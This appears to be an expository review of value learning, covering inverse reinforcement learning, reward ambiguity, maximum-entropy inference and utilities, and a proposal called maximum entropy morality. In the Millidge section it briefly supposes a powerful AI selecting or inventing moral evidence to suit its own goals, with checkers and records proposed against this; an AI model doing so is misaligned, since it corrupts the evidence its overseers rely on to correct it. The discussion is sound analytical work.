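# Least-committal beliefs about human values: maximum entropy, worst-case loss and their critics

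## What the data leave open about a person's values

Value learning is the part of AI research in which designers let a machine infer what people want instead of specifying its goals themselves. The machine learns from people's behaviour, the comparisons they make or their statements, and then acts on what it infers. Such evidence rarely singles out one account of what a person cares about. It may establish an average, or a ranking of a few outcomes, and still fit many different sets of values.

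Schools of thought differ on what the system should believe about the possibilities that remain. One would have it adopt the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most spread-out probability distribution that agrees with the data, because any other would add commitments the data do not support. Another starts from action and would have the system choose whatever does least badly in the worst case. Critics of both would have it keep a set of beliefs, or begin with real knowledge about people.

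### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Most of the technical work borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A reward function assigns each situation or action a number for how much it is worth. A policy specifies which action, or mix of actions, to take in each situation. It is optimal for a reward function when no other policy collects more reward on average. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual process of finding a policy from a reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as looking for the reward function that best explains an expert's observed trajectories (sequences of situations and actions).

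There are far too many possible situations to learn a separate reward for each. Researchers therefore describe behaviour by features, measured properties such as the length of a trip or the number of left turns, and often take reward to be a weighted sum of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) did this in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles of driving. They reduced each route to 22 counts, which recorded the miles driven on each category of road and the number of turns of each kind. The reward cannot reflect anything those counts miss, such as a driver's fondness for a view. The data provide an average for each count, and the task is to find weights that explain the drivers' routes.

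The approach now extends to language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews their alignment as a case of inverse reinforcement learning, with reward models built from human data. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) inferred a reward from 4,000 example answers that GPT-5.1 had written for adult or child users. The reward used only eight features, including answer length and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They fine-tuned a small model on the examples, then trained it on this reward. The resulting model beat the original in 85.8 percent of comparisons decided by a judge model, against 73.8 percent when the reward was the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. This suggests that the examples carry information about how to weight the features. However, the reward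 cannot distinguish between answers that score the same on all eight features.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

If a reward function gives zero to everything, every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal. Any behaviour then fits the hypothesis that the person values nothing. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) call the existence of a large set of rewards that fit "degeneracy". A reward function that gives the same positive number everywhere also fits any behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) warn that a program searching for a reward consistent with the data may return this constant reward.

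These empty cases are easy to rule out by hand, but many sensible rewards remain. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a handful of states. In state 1 the expert always takes an action that leads back to state 1 with probability 0.4, and to states 2 and 3 with probability 0.3 each. The expert may value state 1, or may only pass through it for the chance of reaching state 2 or state 3, and its behavior would be the same in each case.

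More data of the same kind need not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what even unlimited data would fail to reveal. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each situation s, and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

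where γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Along any trajectory the added terms cancel one another, except for −Φ of the starting situation. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not move, though R and R′ may look nothing alike. The ambiguity does have limits. For a standard model of a noisy demonstrator in one fixed environment, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a proof that only two things stay open: shaping, and the rewards of situations and actions that never occur in the demonstrator's behaviour.

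This ambiguity doesn't matter if every reward that fits the data leads to the same optimal policy, because a system that only needs a good policy can then use any of them. Skalse and colleagues find that this holds for most kinds of data as long as the system acts in the environment where it learned. It can fail when the environment changes. In an invented example, an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal odds. One reward gives 1 to each outcome, and another gives 10 to A and −8 to B. Both average 1, so a person who maximizes average reward behaves identically under either. In a new environment where A occurs nine times in ten, the action is still worth 1 under the first reward but 8.2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for actions whose consequences differ between the two environments, the learned reward can be wrong by any amount. Their theorem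 requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself, which is a natural assumption about people.

### The feasible set

The feasible set contains all the reward functions consistent with the data. Each kind of feedback implies its own set, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025) list several in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. J(π, r) is the average total reward that policy π collects under reward function r, and G(A, r) is the total reward along a single trajectory A.

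| Feedback | Reward functions that remain |
|---|---|
| An optimal demonstrator follows policy π | every r for which J(π, r) equals the highest total any policy reaches |
| A demonstrator follows π and falls at most ε short of optimal | every r for which J(π, r) is within ε of that highest total |
| The person ranks trajectory B at least as high as trajectory A | every r with G(A, r) ≤ G(B, r) |
| The person picks B over A with frequency q, and errs more often when the two are close | every r with G(B, r) − G(A, r) = log(q / (1 − q)) |

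The true reward has to satisfy every piece of feedback, so combining feedback means intersecting the sets of rewards that each piece allows. A driver who pays a two-dollar toll to save ten minutes values a minute at 20 cents or more. If the same driver refuses a five-dollar toll for the same saving, the value is at most 50 cents. Together, the two choices are consistent with any value from 20 to 50 cents and give no reason to favor an estimate of 35 over one of 22.

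Adding a demonstrator can therefore only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues show that it shrinks when the new demonstrator does things no earlier one did and is close enough to optimal. Their guarantees assume that ε accurately measures how far a demonstrator falls short of optimal. If ε is too low, the set may exclude the true reward.

The zero reward satisfies the first three rows of the table. It fails the fourth unless q is exactly one half, so noisy choices can carry more information than consistent ones. If a person picks B 73 percent of the time, we can infer a gap of about 1 between the two totals, but if they always pick B, we can infer only which total is larger. Skalse and colleagues caution that this extra information depends heavily on the precise form of the noise. Real people may err in some other way, and we cannot separate their values from their biases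 using behaviour alone, so the inference always depends on an assumed model of how they choose.

### Uncertainty about behaviour and uncertainty about values

A system can be unsure what a person will do, which calls for a probability distribution over behaviour, or unsure what the person values, which calls for a distribution over reward functions. For a driver, the first gives a probability to each route the driver might take, and the second to each thing the driver might care about. Either kind of uncertainty can occur without the other. A driver known to care only about speed is still unpredictable when two routes are equally fast. A driver who takes the same road every day is predictable, but may like it because it is quick, quiet or familiar, so the driver's values remain uncertain.

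A forecast of behaviour does not determine a belief about values. A system might give a probability of one half to each of two routes a driver could take. That forecast is consistent with believing that the driver is indifferent, and also with believing that the driver strongly prefers one route but not knowing which. The difference matters if the system has to choose the route itself, because it risks choosing the wrong one only if the driver has a preference.

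The literature often conflates uncertainty about a person's behaviour with uncertainty about their values. Ziebart and colleagues maximize entropy over paths, which describe behaviour. Their method returns a single set of reward weights and attaches no probability to any other set. Ramachandran and Amir do put a distribution on reward functions. They start with a prior, treat the expert's actions as evidence and update by Bayes' rule. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) describes the path-based method as finding "a most non-committal reward function", but the distribution in the paper's equations ranges over trajectories, so the method is non-committal about behaviour rather than about the reward function.

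Spreading belief evenly over rewards does not spread it evenly over policies. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) examine a uniform prior on rewards between −1 and 1, which looks neutral but makes some policies more likely than others to be the expert's optimal one.

### Beliefs, losses and acts

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the expected value of −log p(x), which is H(P) = −Σ p(x) log p(x). With natural logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.33.

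Log loss scores a forecast as −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome x that occurred. A forecaster who gave heads a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if the coin lands heads and 2.30 if it lands tails.

The expected loss of an act a under a distribution P is its average loss, L(P, a) = E_P[L(X, a)]. If the coin is fair, the 0.9 forecast has an expected log loss of 1.20, and a forecast of one half has 0.69, which is again the fair coin's entropy. As Grünwald and Dawid (2004) explain in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, even someone who knows the distribution cannot get an expected log loss below its entropy, and can reach it only by announcing the distribution itself.

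A belief here is a probability distribution. An act is something the system does, such as reporting an estimate, following a policy or sending a message, and a loss function connects the two. Ramachandran and Amir first infer a distribution over rewards from the data, then use the loss to choose an estimate or policy. The mean reward minimizes expected squared error, and the median minimizes expected absolute error. If the loss is a policy's shortfall, the best choice is the policy that is optimal for the mean reward.

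Under log loss the distinction is less clear, because the act is to announce a distribution. Grünwald and Dawid still treat the announcement as a move in a game, and they let the decision maker announce any distribution, even one that contradicts the data.

### A person's concern for privacy

In a small constructed example, an assistant program handles someone's messages, and it matters how much that person cares about privacy. This concern, X, can be 0 (weak), 1 (moderate) or 2 (strong), and the data fix only its average, 1.4. Since X describes what the person values, a distribution over X is a belief about values. The example assumes that a measured average can serve as the mean of the system's belief, which is disputable.

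The constraint set contains all the probability distributions that agree with the measured statistics. Here it is easy to write down. Let t be the probability of weak concern. The three probabilities sum to 1, and the average requires that the probability of moderate concern plus twice the probability of strong concern equal 1.4. Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that strong concern is more probable than weak concern by 0.4. So the distributions are

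p = (t, 0.6 − 2t, 0.4 + t), with t between 0 and 0.3.

The middle probability would be negative beyond 0.3. The constraint set is a line segment, and each point on it is a complete belief about X. The members of the feasible set, by contrast, are candidate values. If each level of X stands for one reward function, the average rules out none of the three, but it does rule out certainty, since no distribution on the line puts all its weight on a single level.

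| t | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Best estimate of X, squared error | Best estimate of X, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2 |

How much the missing information matters depends on the act. An assistant that reports an estimate and is scored by squared error can ignore t, because 1.4 is the best report for every t. If it is scored by absolute error, the best report jumps from 1 to 2 as t passes 0.1, and the data don't determine which side of 0.1 t is on. If the act is forwarding a message without asking, and this wrongs the person only if the concern is strong, the probability of wronging them could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent.

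## The case for maximum-entropy beliefs

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 that anyone who knows only some averages should adopt the maximum-entropy distribution consistent with them. *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Shore and Johnson, 1978) quotes his argument that choosing any other distribution with those averages would be an "arbitrary assumption of information which by hypothesis we do not have".

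In the privacy example, an assistant could fit the data and still give weak concern a probability of 5 percent. It would then accept odds of 19 to 1 against weak concern, although the average of 1.4 fits a probability of 25 percent just as well. Whoever chose 5 percent must have relied on something other than the data. But the same is true of every other number, including the one that maximizes entropy, and most of the case for maximum entropy consists of attempts to answer this objection.

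In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) demanded that the same information always lead to the same probabilities. He rejected both the position of the many statisticians who refused to assign probabilities without frequency data and that of the "personalistic" school, which allowed two people with the same information to hold different beliefs. In value learning, his requirement means that two assistants with the same records of a person should reach the same beliefs about that person, whatever their designers think.

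The demand covers only what Jaynes calls testable information, meaning information that any proposed distribution clearly either agrees with or does not. "The average is 1.4" is testable, but Jaynes gives the 
example of learning that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might exceed 100, which is not. Much of what people reveal about their values is more like the information about Jones than like an average, and someone has to translate it into a constraint before applying the principle.

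### The exponential form

Suppose X can take the values x₁, …, xₙ, and the data fix the average of some function f(X) at F. The task is to choose p₁, …, pₙ so that −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is as large as possible, while the probabilities sum to 1 and Σ pᵢ f(xᵢ) = F. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each constraint and adds the results to the entropy:

L = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ − α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ pᵢ f(xᵢ) − F).

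At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

−log pᵢ − 1 − α + λf(xᵢ) = 0.

Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = exp(λf(xᵢ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(λf(xⱼ)).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, which determines α, and the required average determines λ. Entropy curves downward in every direction, so it has only one maximum. If the data fix several averages, the exponent has one term for each, λ₁f₁(xᵢ) + λ₂f₂(xᵢ) and so on.

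In the privacy example f(X) is X itself. Write r for exp(λ). The probabilities of weak, moderate and strong concern are then proportional to 1, r and r², and the average has to be 1.4:

(r + 2r²) / (1 + r + r²) = 1.4, or 0.6r² − 0.4r − 1.4 = 0.

The positive solution is r = 1.897, so Z is 6.495 and

p = (0.154, 0.292, 0.554).

In the maximum-entropy distribution, each step up in concern multiplies the probability by 1.897. This distribution is the point t = 0.154 on the line of possible beliefs and has an entropy of 0.975, compared with 0.673 and 0.611 at the ends of the line. A uniform distribution would have an entropy of 1.099, but the average rules it out.

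The solution settles questions that the average left open. It makes strong concern more likely than not, so an assistant scored by absolute error should report 2. It also puts the probability that forwarding a message unasked would wrong the person at 55 percent, where the average allowed anything from 40 to 70 percent.

New information changes the belief only if it conflicts with what the belief already implies. Jaynes shows that when a further average matches the one implied by the distribution, its multiplier is zero. Learning that moderate concern has a probability of 0.292 would therefore change nothing for the assistant, while learning that the probability is 0.5 would lower that of weak concern to 0.05. If the average is impossible, such as 2.5, the equations have no solution. The exponential form keeps each level's probability positive unless the data force it to zero, so later evidence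 can still raise it.

The spread of a maximum-entropy distribution also indicates how reliable its estimates are. Jaynes gives the example of an impurity atom in a crystal, where experiments had fixed one average at 0.3. The maximum-entropy estimate of a related quantity, which could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, was 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.35. Jaynes concludes that no accurate estimate is possible from so little data. The privacy belief is similarly uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 2, so an assistant that adopts it has definite probabilities but little confidence in any particular value.

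### Why entropy and not another measure of spread

Entropy is one way to measure how evenly a distribution is spread. One could instead minimize the sum of the squared probabilities, which is smallest for a uniform distribution, or take the midpoint of the line. In the privacy example, all three rules give nearly the same belief.

They differ when there are two things to be uncertain about. In another constructed case, the data give a probability of 0.8 that a person cares about privacy and 0.8 that they care about punctuality, but no evidence on whether the two are correlated.

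| Rule | Weak, moderate, strong privacy concern | Cares about both | Privacy only | Punctuality only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize entropy | 0.154, 0.292, 0.554 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Minimize the sum of squares | 0.133, 0.333, 0.533 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Take the midpoint | 0.150, 0.300, 0.550 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Maximum entropy treats the two concerns as independent, so the probability that the person has both is 0.8 times 0.8, or 0.64. The sum-of-squares rule makes it impossible for the person to care about neither, and the midpoint rule makes the two concerns positively correlated. Both rules assume a connection between the concerns without evidence.

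Jaynes guessed in 1968 that someone could prove that no measure other than entropy would do. Shore and Johnson set out to prove this ten years later, and published their proof in a journal in 1980. Earlier defences started from the fact that Shannon's entropy is the only measure of uncertainty that meets certain natural conditions. Shore and Johnson thought this was the wrong place to start because it doesn't explain why anyone should maximize uncertainty, so they put their conditions on the method of inference itself. *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (2021) credits them with identifying the correct goal, despite decades of dispute over their axioms.

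The four axioms are all based on the idea that different ways of solving the same problem should give the same answer.

Shore and Johnson's first axiom, uniqueness, requires the method to return a single distribution. This excludes any method that reports every distribution that satisfies the constraints. People who would rather keep a set of beliefs therefore reject this axiom.

Invariance requires that the choice of coordinates not affect the resulting belief. An assistant that measures concern on a continuous scale should reach the same belief if it measures the square of that scale instead. Plain entropy violates this requirement for continuous quantities, because a distribution that is uniform on one scale is not uniform on the other. Shore and Johnson avoid the problem by measuring entropy relative to a starting distribution, which changes along with the scale.

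Under system independence, an assistant with independent information about two independent systems should get the same result whether it treats them together or treats them separately and multiplies the probabilities. The sum of squares and the midpoint both fail this requirement, as the case of privacy and punctuality shows.

Subset independence applies the same idea within a single subject. Suppose a person's main privacy worry is one of four people: an employer, a colleague, a parent or a sibling. Evidence about the relative odds of the employer and the colleague should not change the relative odds of the parent and the sibling. This rules out methods in which learning about one group of possibilities changes the relative odds within another.

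Shore and Johnson conclude that any method that satisfies the axioms gives the same answers as maximizing entropy or, if the starting distribution is non-uniform, as staying as close to that distribution as the data allow. Johnson and Shore (1983) corrected the proof in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"*, because the four axioms do not suffice when outcomes are discrete, as in the privacy example. They added a fifth axiom, under which a belief must stay unchanged when new information already agrees with it.

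Critics have concentrated on system independence. Karbelkar (1986), in *On the axiomatic approach to the maximum entropy principle of inference*, and Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, deny that a reasonable version of this axiom singles out Shannon's entropy. They argue that a whole family of entropies satisfies it. The dispute is about what "independent" covers. If the assistant knows that privacy and punctuality are unrelated, it considers only joint distributions that are the product of a distribution for each. The sum of squares of such a distribution is the product of the two separate sums, so minimizing it jointly or separately gives the same answer, and the rule of minimizing the sum of squares satisfies the axiom. The rule fails only if the axiom also applies when the assistant merely lacks evidence of a connection. Shore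 and Johnson need this stronger reading. It amounts to assuming no connection until evidence of one appears, which is sensible but goes beyond consistency.

A similar argument has gone on in physics. Constantino Tsallis, who works with alternative entropies, holds that the Shore and Johnson axioms do not apply to a wide class of complex systems. *Reply to C. Tsallis' "Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms"* (2015) defends them, and the same researchers had argued earlier that maximizing other entropies builds biases into the resulting models. The connections between human values seem closer to strong than weak, since someone who guards their messages probably also guards their location. Defenders can answer that a designer who knows this should enter it as a constraint, but the method then depends on the quality of the designer's list of known connections.

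*A note on the inevitability of maximum entropy* (Paris and Vencovská, 1990) takes a logical approach and derives the same rule from principles of common-sense reasoning. Under principles of this type, renaming the outcomes or adding irrelevant information should not change the beliefs, a small change in the data should have only a small effect, and a belief should not rule out what the data allow. The sum of squares violates the last principle when it gives "neither" a probability of zero. *Common sense and maximum entropy* (Paris, 1998) later argued that a single common-sense principle is enough, in what Paris calls a rather narrow setting.

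If one accepts the strong reading of independence, these results answer the objection that every number is equally arbitrary. The 15.4 percent probability of weak concern comes from a rule that treats every problem alike, and no simple rival comes from such a rule. The results do not show that the number is close to the truth. Another defence, from decision theory, is that the maximum-entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case log loss.

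### Counting sequences

Jaynes also had a counting argument, which doesn't rely on uncertainty or consistency. If we list every sequence of M entries, each 0, 1 or 2, with an average of 1.4, some combinations of frequencies for 0, 1 and 2 will appear far more often than others, because they can be arranged in more ways.

With 100 entries, for instance, one could have 15 zeros, 30 ones and 55 twos, or 5 zeros, 50 ones and 45 twos. Both average 1.4, but the first mixture, which is close to the maximum-entropy distribution, has about 99,000 times as many arrangements. In general, if the outcomes occur m₁, …, mₙ times, the number of arrangements is

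W = M! / (m₁! … mₙ!).

As M grows, (log W)/M approaches the entropy of the frequencies, so a set of frequencies with entropy H has roughly exp(M(H − H′)) times as many arrangements as one with a lower entropy H′. In the example, this ratio exceeds 10⁵¹ at 1,000 entries, and more than 95 percent of sequences with the right average contain between 14 and 17 percent zeros.

Jaynes claims that the maximum-entropy frequencies are overwhelmingly likely only if the analysis includes every constraint that operates in the experiment. Classical physics left out the constraint that energy comes in discrete levels, and around 1900 its predictions of properties such as heat capacity turned out wrong. Jaynes counts this as a success for the method, because the wrong predictions showed that something was missing. However, physicists could repeat their measurements, and each measurement involved an enormous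 number of particles.

Whether the counting argument covers one person's values depends on what X is. Suppose concern for privacy varies from message to message and averages 1.4 over a thousand messages. The argument then applies to the frequencies, provided that nothing else shapes the sequence, which is a strong assumption. If the person's concern is strong for every medical message and moderate for all the others, and two messages in five are medical, the true frequencies are 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and the count is badly misleading. The argument could also apply to a large group of users whose average is 1.4, with the person as a random member.

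If X is a settled trait, there is no sequence to count. A person whose concern is always strong produces only twos, which average 2. The count would then describe an imaginary population and would depend on assuming that the three levels start out equally likely. Jaynes did not consider this a defect in the principle, whose main purpose was to handle cases without repeated experiments. In those cases, however, the axioms or the original objection to arbitrary assumptions must justify the principle.

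### Utilities from a ranking

Decision analysts have also used the principle to fill in a person's values, not just to form a belief about one feature of them. They often know how the person ranks the possible outcomes, but need utilities, numbers that also show how much better one outcome is than another. The standard definition gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. An outcome has utility 0.7 if the person is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worst.

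A ranking of K outcomes leaves K − 1 steps in utility between neighbours. Abbas, in *Maximum Entropy Utility* (2006), observes that these steps are never negative and add up to 1, like probabilities. The steps are not themselves probabilities, but these shared mathematical properties make it possible to compute their entropy and maximize it. If only the ranking is known, every step then equals 1/(K − 1), so five outcomes get utilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

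For a continuous quantity such as money, the slope of the utility function replaces the steps. If the analyst knows only the lowest and highest amounts, entropy is greatest when the slope is constant, which makes utility a straight line. The person is then risk neutral and values a gamble at its average payoff.

A straight-line utility function still seems to be an assumption. Abbas discusses a decision maker facing amounts from $0 to $1 million, whose true utility is exponential with a risk tolerance of $300,000. That person would swap an even chance of $0 or $1 million for about $197,000 in cash, whereas the straight line gives a price of $500,000.

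Abbas defends the straight-line utility curve by arguing that any other choice would favour a direction. The straight line is the boundary between risk-averse and risk-seeking curves, which bend in opposite directions. Among exponential curves, entropy peaks at the straight line and falls off equally on both sides. An analyst who assumes either risk aversion or risk seeking without evidence is adding something to the data. The straight line is only a starting point. When the analyst observes the decision maker choosing between gambles, each choice becomes a constraint that can bend the curve. An analyst who knows that the person is risk averse can replace the straight line with a curved target and stay as close to it as the data permit.

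This shows that risk neutrality treats two kinds of error equally, but not that the errors are equally likely. If most people are risk averse about large sums, one error is more likely than the other. Abbas's party problem, which comes from the decision analyst Ronald Howard, shows how much this difference can matter. Kim must choose whether to hold a party outdoors, on the porch or indoors, and the weather may be sunny or rainy. The last two columns of the table apply Abbas's rule to Kim's ranking alone and to the dollar range alone.

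| Outcome | Worth to Kim | Kim's utility | From the ranking | From the dollar range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, sunny | $100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Porch, sunny | $90 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Indoors, rainy | $50 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Indoors, sunny | $40 | 0.57 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Porch, rainy | $20 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Outdoors, rainy | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the chance of sun is 80 percent, Kim's own utilities favour the porch (0.824) over outdoors (0.8). Outdoors scores higher in both maximum-entropy columns, so following either would expose Kim to a one-in-five chance of the worst outcome. The two columns also differ, because equal steps between outcomes are not equal steps in dollars.

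### One utility function or a belief over many

Abbas maximizes the entropy of the steps within a single utility function, whereas a value-learning system that is unsure what someone wants needs a probability distribution over utility functions. The two are easy to confuse because both involve maximizing an entropy and start from the same ranking.

Abbas connects them through the utility simplex, the set of all possible lists of steps. Each point in it is a complete utility function that respects the ranking. With no other information, Abbas assumes that the person's true utility function is equally likely to be anywhere in this set. Under this uniform belief over utility functions, each step averages 1/(K − 1), so the mean utility function is the one that maximizes the entropy of the steps.

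The belief specifies a spread of possible utilities as well as an average. With five outcomes, the middle one has an average utility of 0.5, but there is a 31 percent chance that its utility is below 0.25 or above 0.75. This spread does not affect a single choice between gambles, because expected utility depends only on the average. It does matter if the system can ask a question before choosing, because the answer is worth more when the spread is wide.

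The two methods can also disagree once there is more evidence. With three outcomes, only the utility of the middle one is unknown. If the person prefers it to a gamble with a 30 percent chance of the best outcome and a 70 percent chance of the worst, its utility must be at least 0.3. Equal steps put it at 0.5, which already satisfies this constraint, so Abbas's principle leaves the utility function unchanged. A uniform belief over utility functions loses everything below 0.3, so its mean rises to 0.65. The second response seems better because the person's preference is evidence against low utilities, and the first response ignores it.

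A uniform belief over the simplex spreads probability evenly over whole utility functions, but when the ranking is long, it can imply a strong belief about the utility of any one outcome. With 101 ranked outcomes, it gives a probability of about 95 percent that the utility of the middle one lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The system would be nearly certain that the steps between outcomes even out, despite knowing only their order.

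### Maximum entropy over moral views

In August 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed applying the principle on a much larger scale, to the question of what a very powerful AI should aim at. Millidge calls this maximum entropy morality. Millidge thinks that an AI built simply to obey would concentrate power in the hands of whoever commands it, and that an AI with a fixed theory of the good could make today's moral mistakes permanent. Under the proposal, the AI would start with a probability distribution spread very widely over many value systems and narrow it as moral evidence comes in.

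The rule for narrowing it is to minimize relative entropy. If p(v) is the current probability of value system v, the new distribution q is the one that satisfies the new constraints and makes

Σ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v))

as small as possible. The sum is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart, so the rule makes the smallest change that the evidence requires. Starting from a uniform p, it is the same as maximizing entropy. If the three levels of privacy concern were value systems and new evidence raised the average from 1.4 to 1.6, the belief would move from (0.154, 0.292, 0.554) to (0.082, 0.236, 0.682). A value system with a probability of zero stays at zero under this rule, which is why Millidge objects to any AI that begins with complete certainty about one moral theory.

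All this happens inside fixed limits, which Millidge calls a constitutional envelope. The AI must avoid closing off options irreversibly and must keep its moral changes open to inspection. No single agent may dominate the rest, and people must have room to explore values that others think mistaken. Those who already matter morally keep a guaranteed minimum of rights and welfare. People must also remain able to think about morality for themselves, without the AI manipulating them.

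Millidge proposes these limits directly, as a first draft, rather than deriving them from the entropy calculation, and accepts that they have moral content. The hope is that people with very different values can agree on them more easily than on a full account of the good. Such agreement is plausible for a ban on killing everyone, but less so for a rule on how much room to give to values that most people find repugnant.

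Millidge's deliberately broad idea of moral data includes the preferences people express, expressions of suffering, philosophical thought experiments, past changes in moral opinion and research on consciousness. Some of this data would make particular value systems more or less probable, and some would constrain the whole distribution. The proposal leaves open whether there are moral facts for the data to reveal. But without some account of why a thought experiment is evidence, and how strong that evidence is, there are no numbers to put into the maximum-entropy rule. This makes Jaynes's requirement that information be testable a serious obstacle.

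Millidge answers several objections. If the AI maximizes expected value across moral theories, a theory that uses huge numbers will dominate the others, so Millidge would put all theories on a common scale. A fanatical theory might still treat a single act as all that matters. Millidge suggests narrowing the set of theories or penalizing complex ones, and also discounting near-duplicates so that a view doesn't gain weight by appearing in many versions. Maximizing expected value might also favor an act with a 51 percent chance of great good and a 49 percent chance of mass suffering, so Millidge would add extra caution about losses, especially irreversible ones. Finally, a powerful AI might select or invent moral evidence that supports its own goals. Millidge would separate the updating process from the rest of the AI, use independent checkers and keep a full record so that people can reverse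 a bad update.

The answers about complexity and duplicates are large concessions, because they set how much probability each theory has before any evidence arrives, and relative entropy takes those probabilities as given. It may be wiser for an AI to discount complex moral theories, but doing so commits it to a view about morality.

Uncertainty about values does not by itself require the policy Millidge expects, in which the AI lets many value systems flourish roughly in proportion to the evidence for each. An assistant that thinks there is a 55 percent chance that a person cares strongly about privacy has no reason to protect 55 percent of their messages, and it may be sensible to protect all of them. The case for pluralism rests instead on the constitutional limits and on Millidge's argument that moral progress needs people who live by different values. Millidge acknowledges that an AI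 that preserves the conditions for moral progress, and not any particular values, could drift slowly towards a future that people today would reject.

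## How inverse reinforcement learning uses maximum entropy

The best-known use of maximum entropy in value learning is inverse reinforcement learning, where Ziebart and colleagues introduced it in 2008. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a successor to their method as the field's most popular formulation. Both methods apply Jaynes's principle to a person's behaviour and obtain a reward function as a by-product.

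### From average behaviour to a reward

The data are recorded paths, such as a driver's trips. Each path ζ has a list of feature counts f(ζ), and its reward is the weighted sum θ·f(ζ), with unknown weights θ. Averaging the counts over all the recorded paths gives the observed counts f̃. The learner then looks for a probability distribution over paths with the same averages:

Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃.

Usually many distributions satisfy this equation. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, on the ground that any other might favour some paths for reasons the features do not supply. The calculation is the same as for the levels of privacy concern, with paths in place of levels, so the solution has the same exponential form:

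P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ).

The multipliers that enforce the averages now serve as reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e (about 2.72).

To find the weights, the learner adjusts them step by step. The weights that satisfy the constraint are also those that make the recorded paths most probable, and the slope of the log-likelihood is simply

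observed feature counts − expected feature counts.

If the recorded drivers use more highway than the current weights predict, the learner raises the weight on highway miles. It repeats this until the difference is zero. When each action has only one possible outcome, the likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum, so the learner cannot get stuck short of the best fit. Listing every path through a city would take too long, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backward from the destination to get the probability of each turn, then forward from the start to get the expected use of each road.

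In a constructed example, a driver can commute by three routes that differ only in having 0, 1 or 2 miles of riverside road. Over many trips, the driver averages 1.4 riverside miles. A weight of zero on riverside miles makes the routes equally likely, so the predicted average is 1 mile, 0.4 too low. Raising the weight to 0.4 brings the prediction to 1.26, raising it by another 0.14 to 0.54 brings the prediction to 1.34, and the weight settles at 0.64. The three routes then have probabilities of 0.154, 0.292 and 0.554.

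These probabilities are the same as in the privacy example because the arithmetic is identical. There they described how sure an assistant was about someone's values, whereas here they are the predicted chances that the driver will take each route. The only conclusion about the driver's values is the number 0.64 per riverside mile.

### What matching the features guarantees

Suppose the driver's true reward is w per riverside mile. For any w, the maximum-entropy distribution earns an average of 1.4w per trip. Any other distribution that averages 1.4 riverside miles earns the same, such as one that puts 60 percent on the one-mile route and 40 percent on the two-mile route. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the measured features, its average depends only on the averages of those features. A learner that matches those averages therefore earns the same average reward as the demonstrator,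 without needing to know the true weights.

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng established this result in 2004, and Ziebart and colleagues rely on it. The match can be approximate. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) show that if the learner's average features lie within a distance ε of the expert's, and the vector of true weights has length at most 1, the learner's and expert's expected rewards differ by at most ε.

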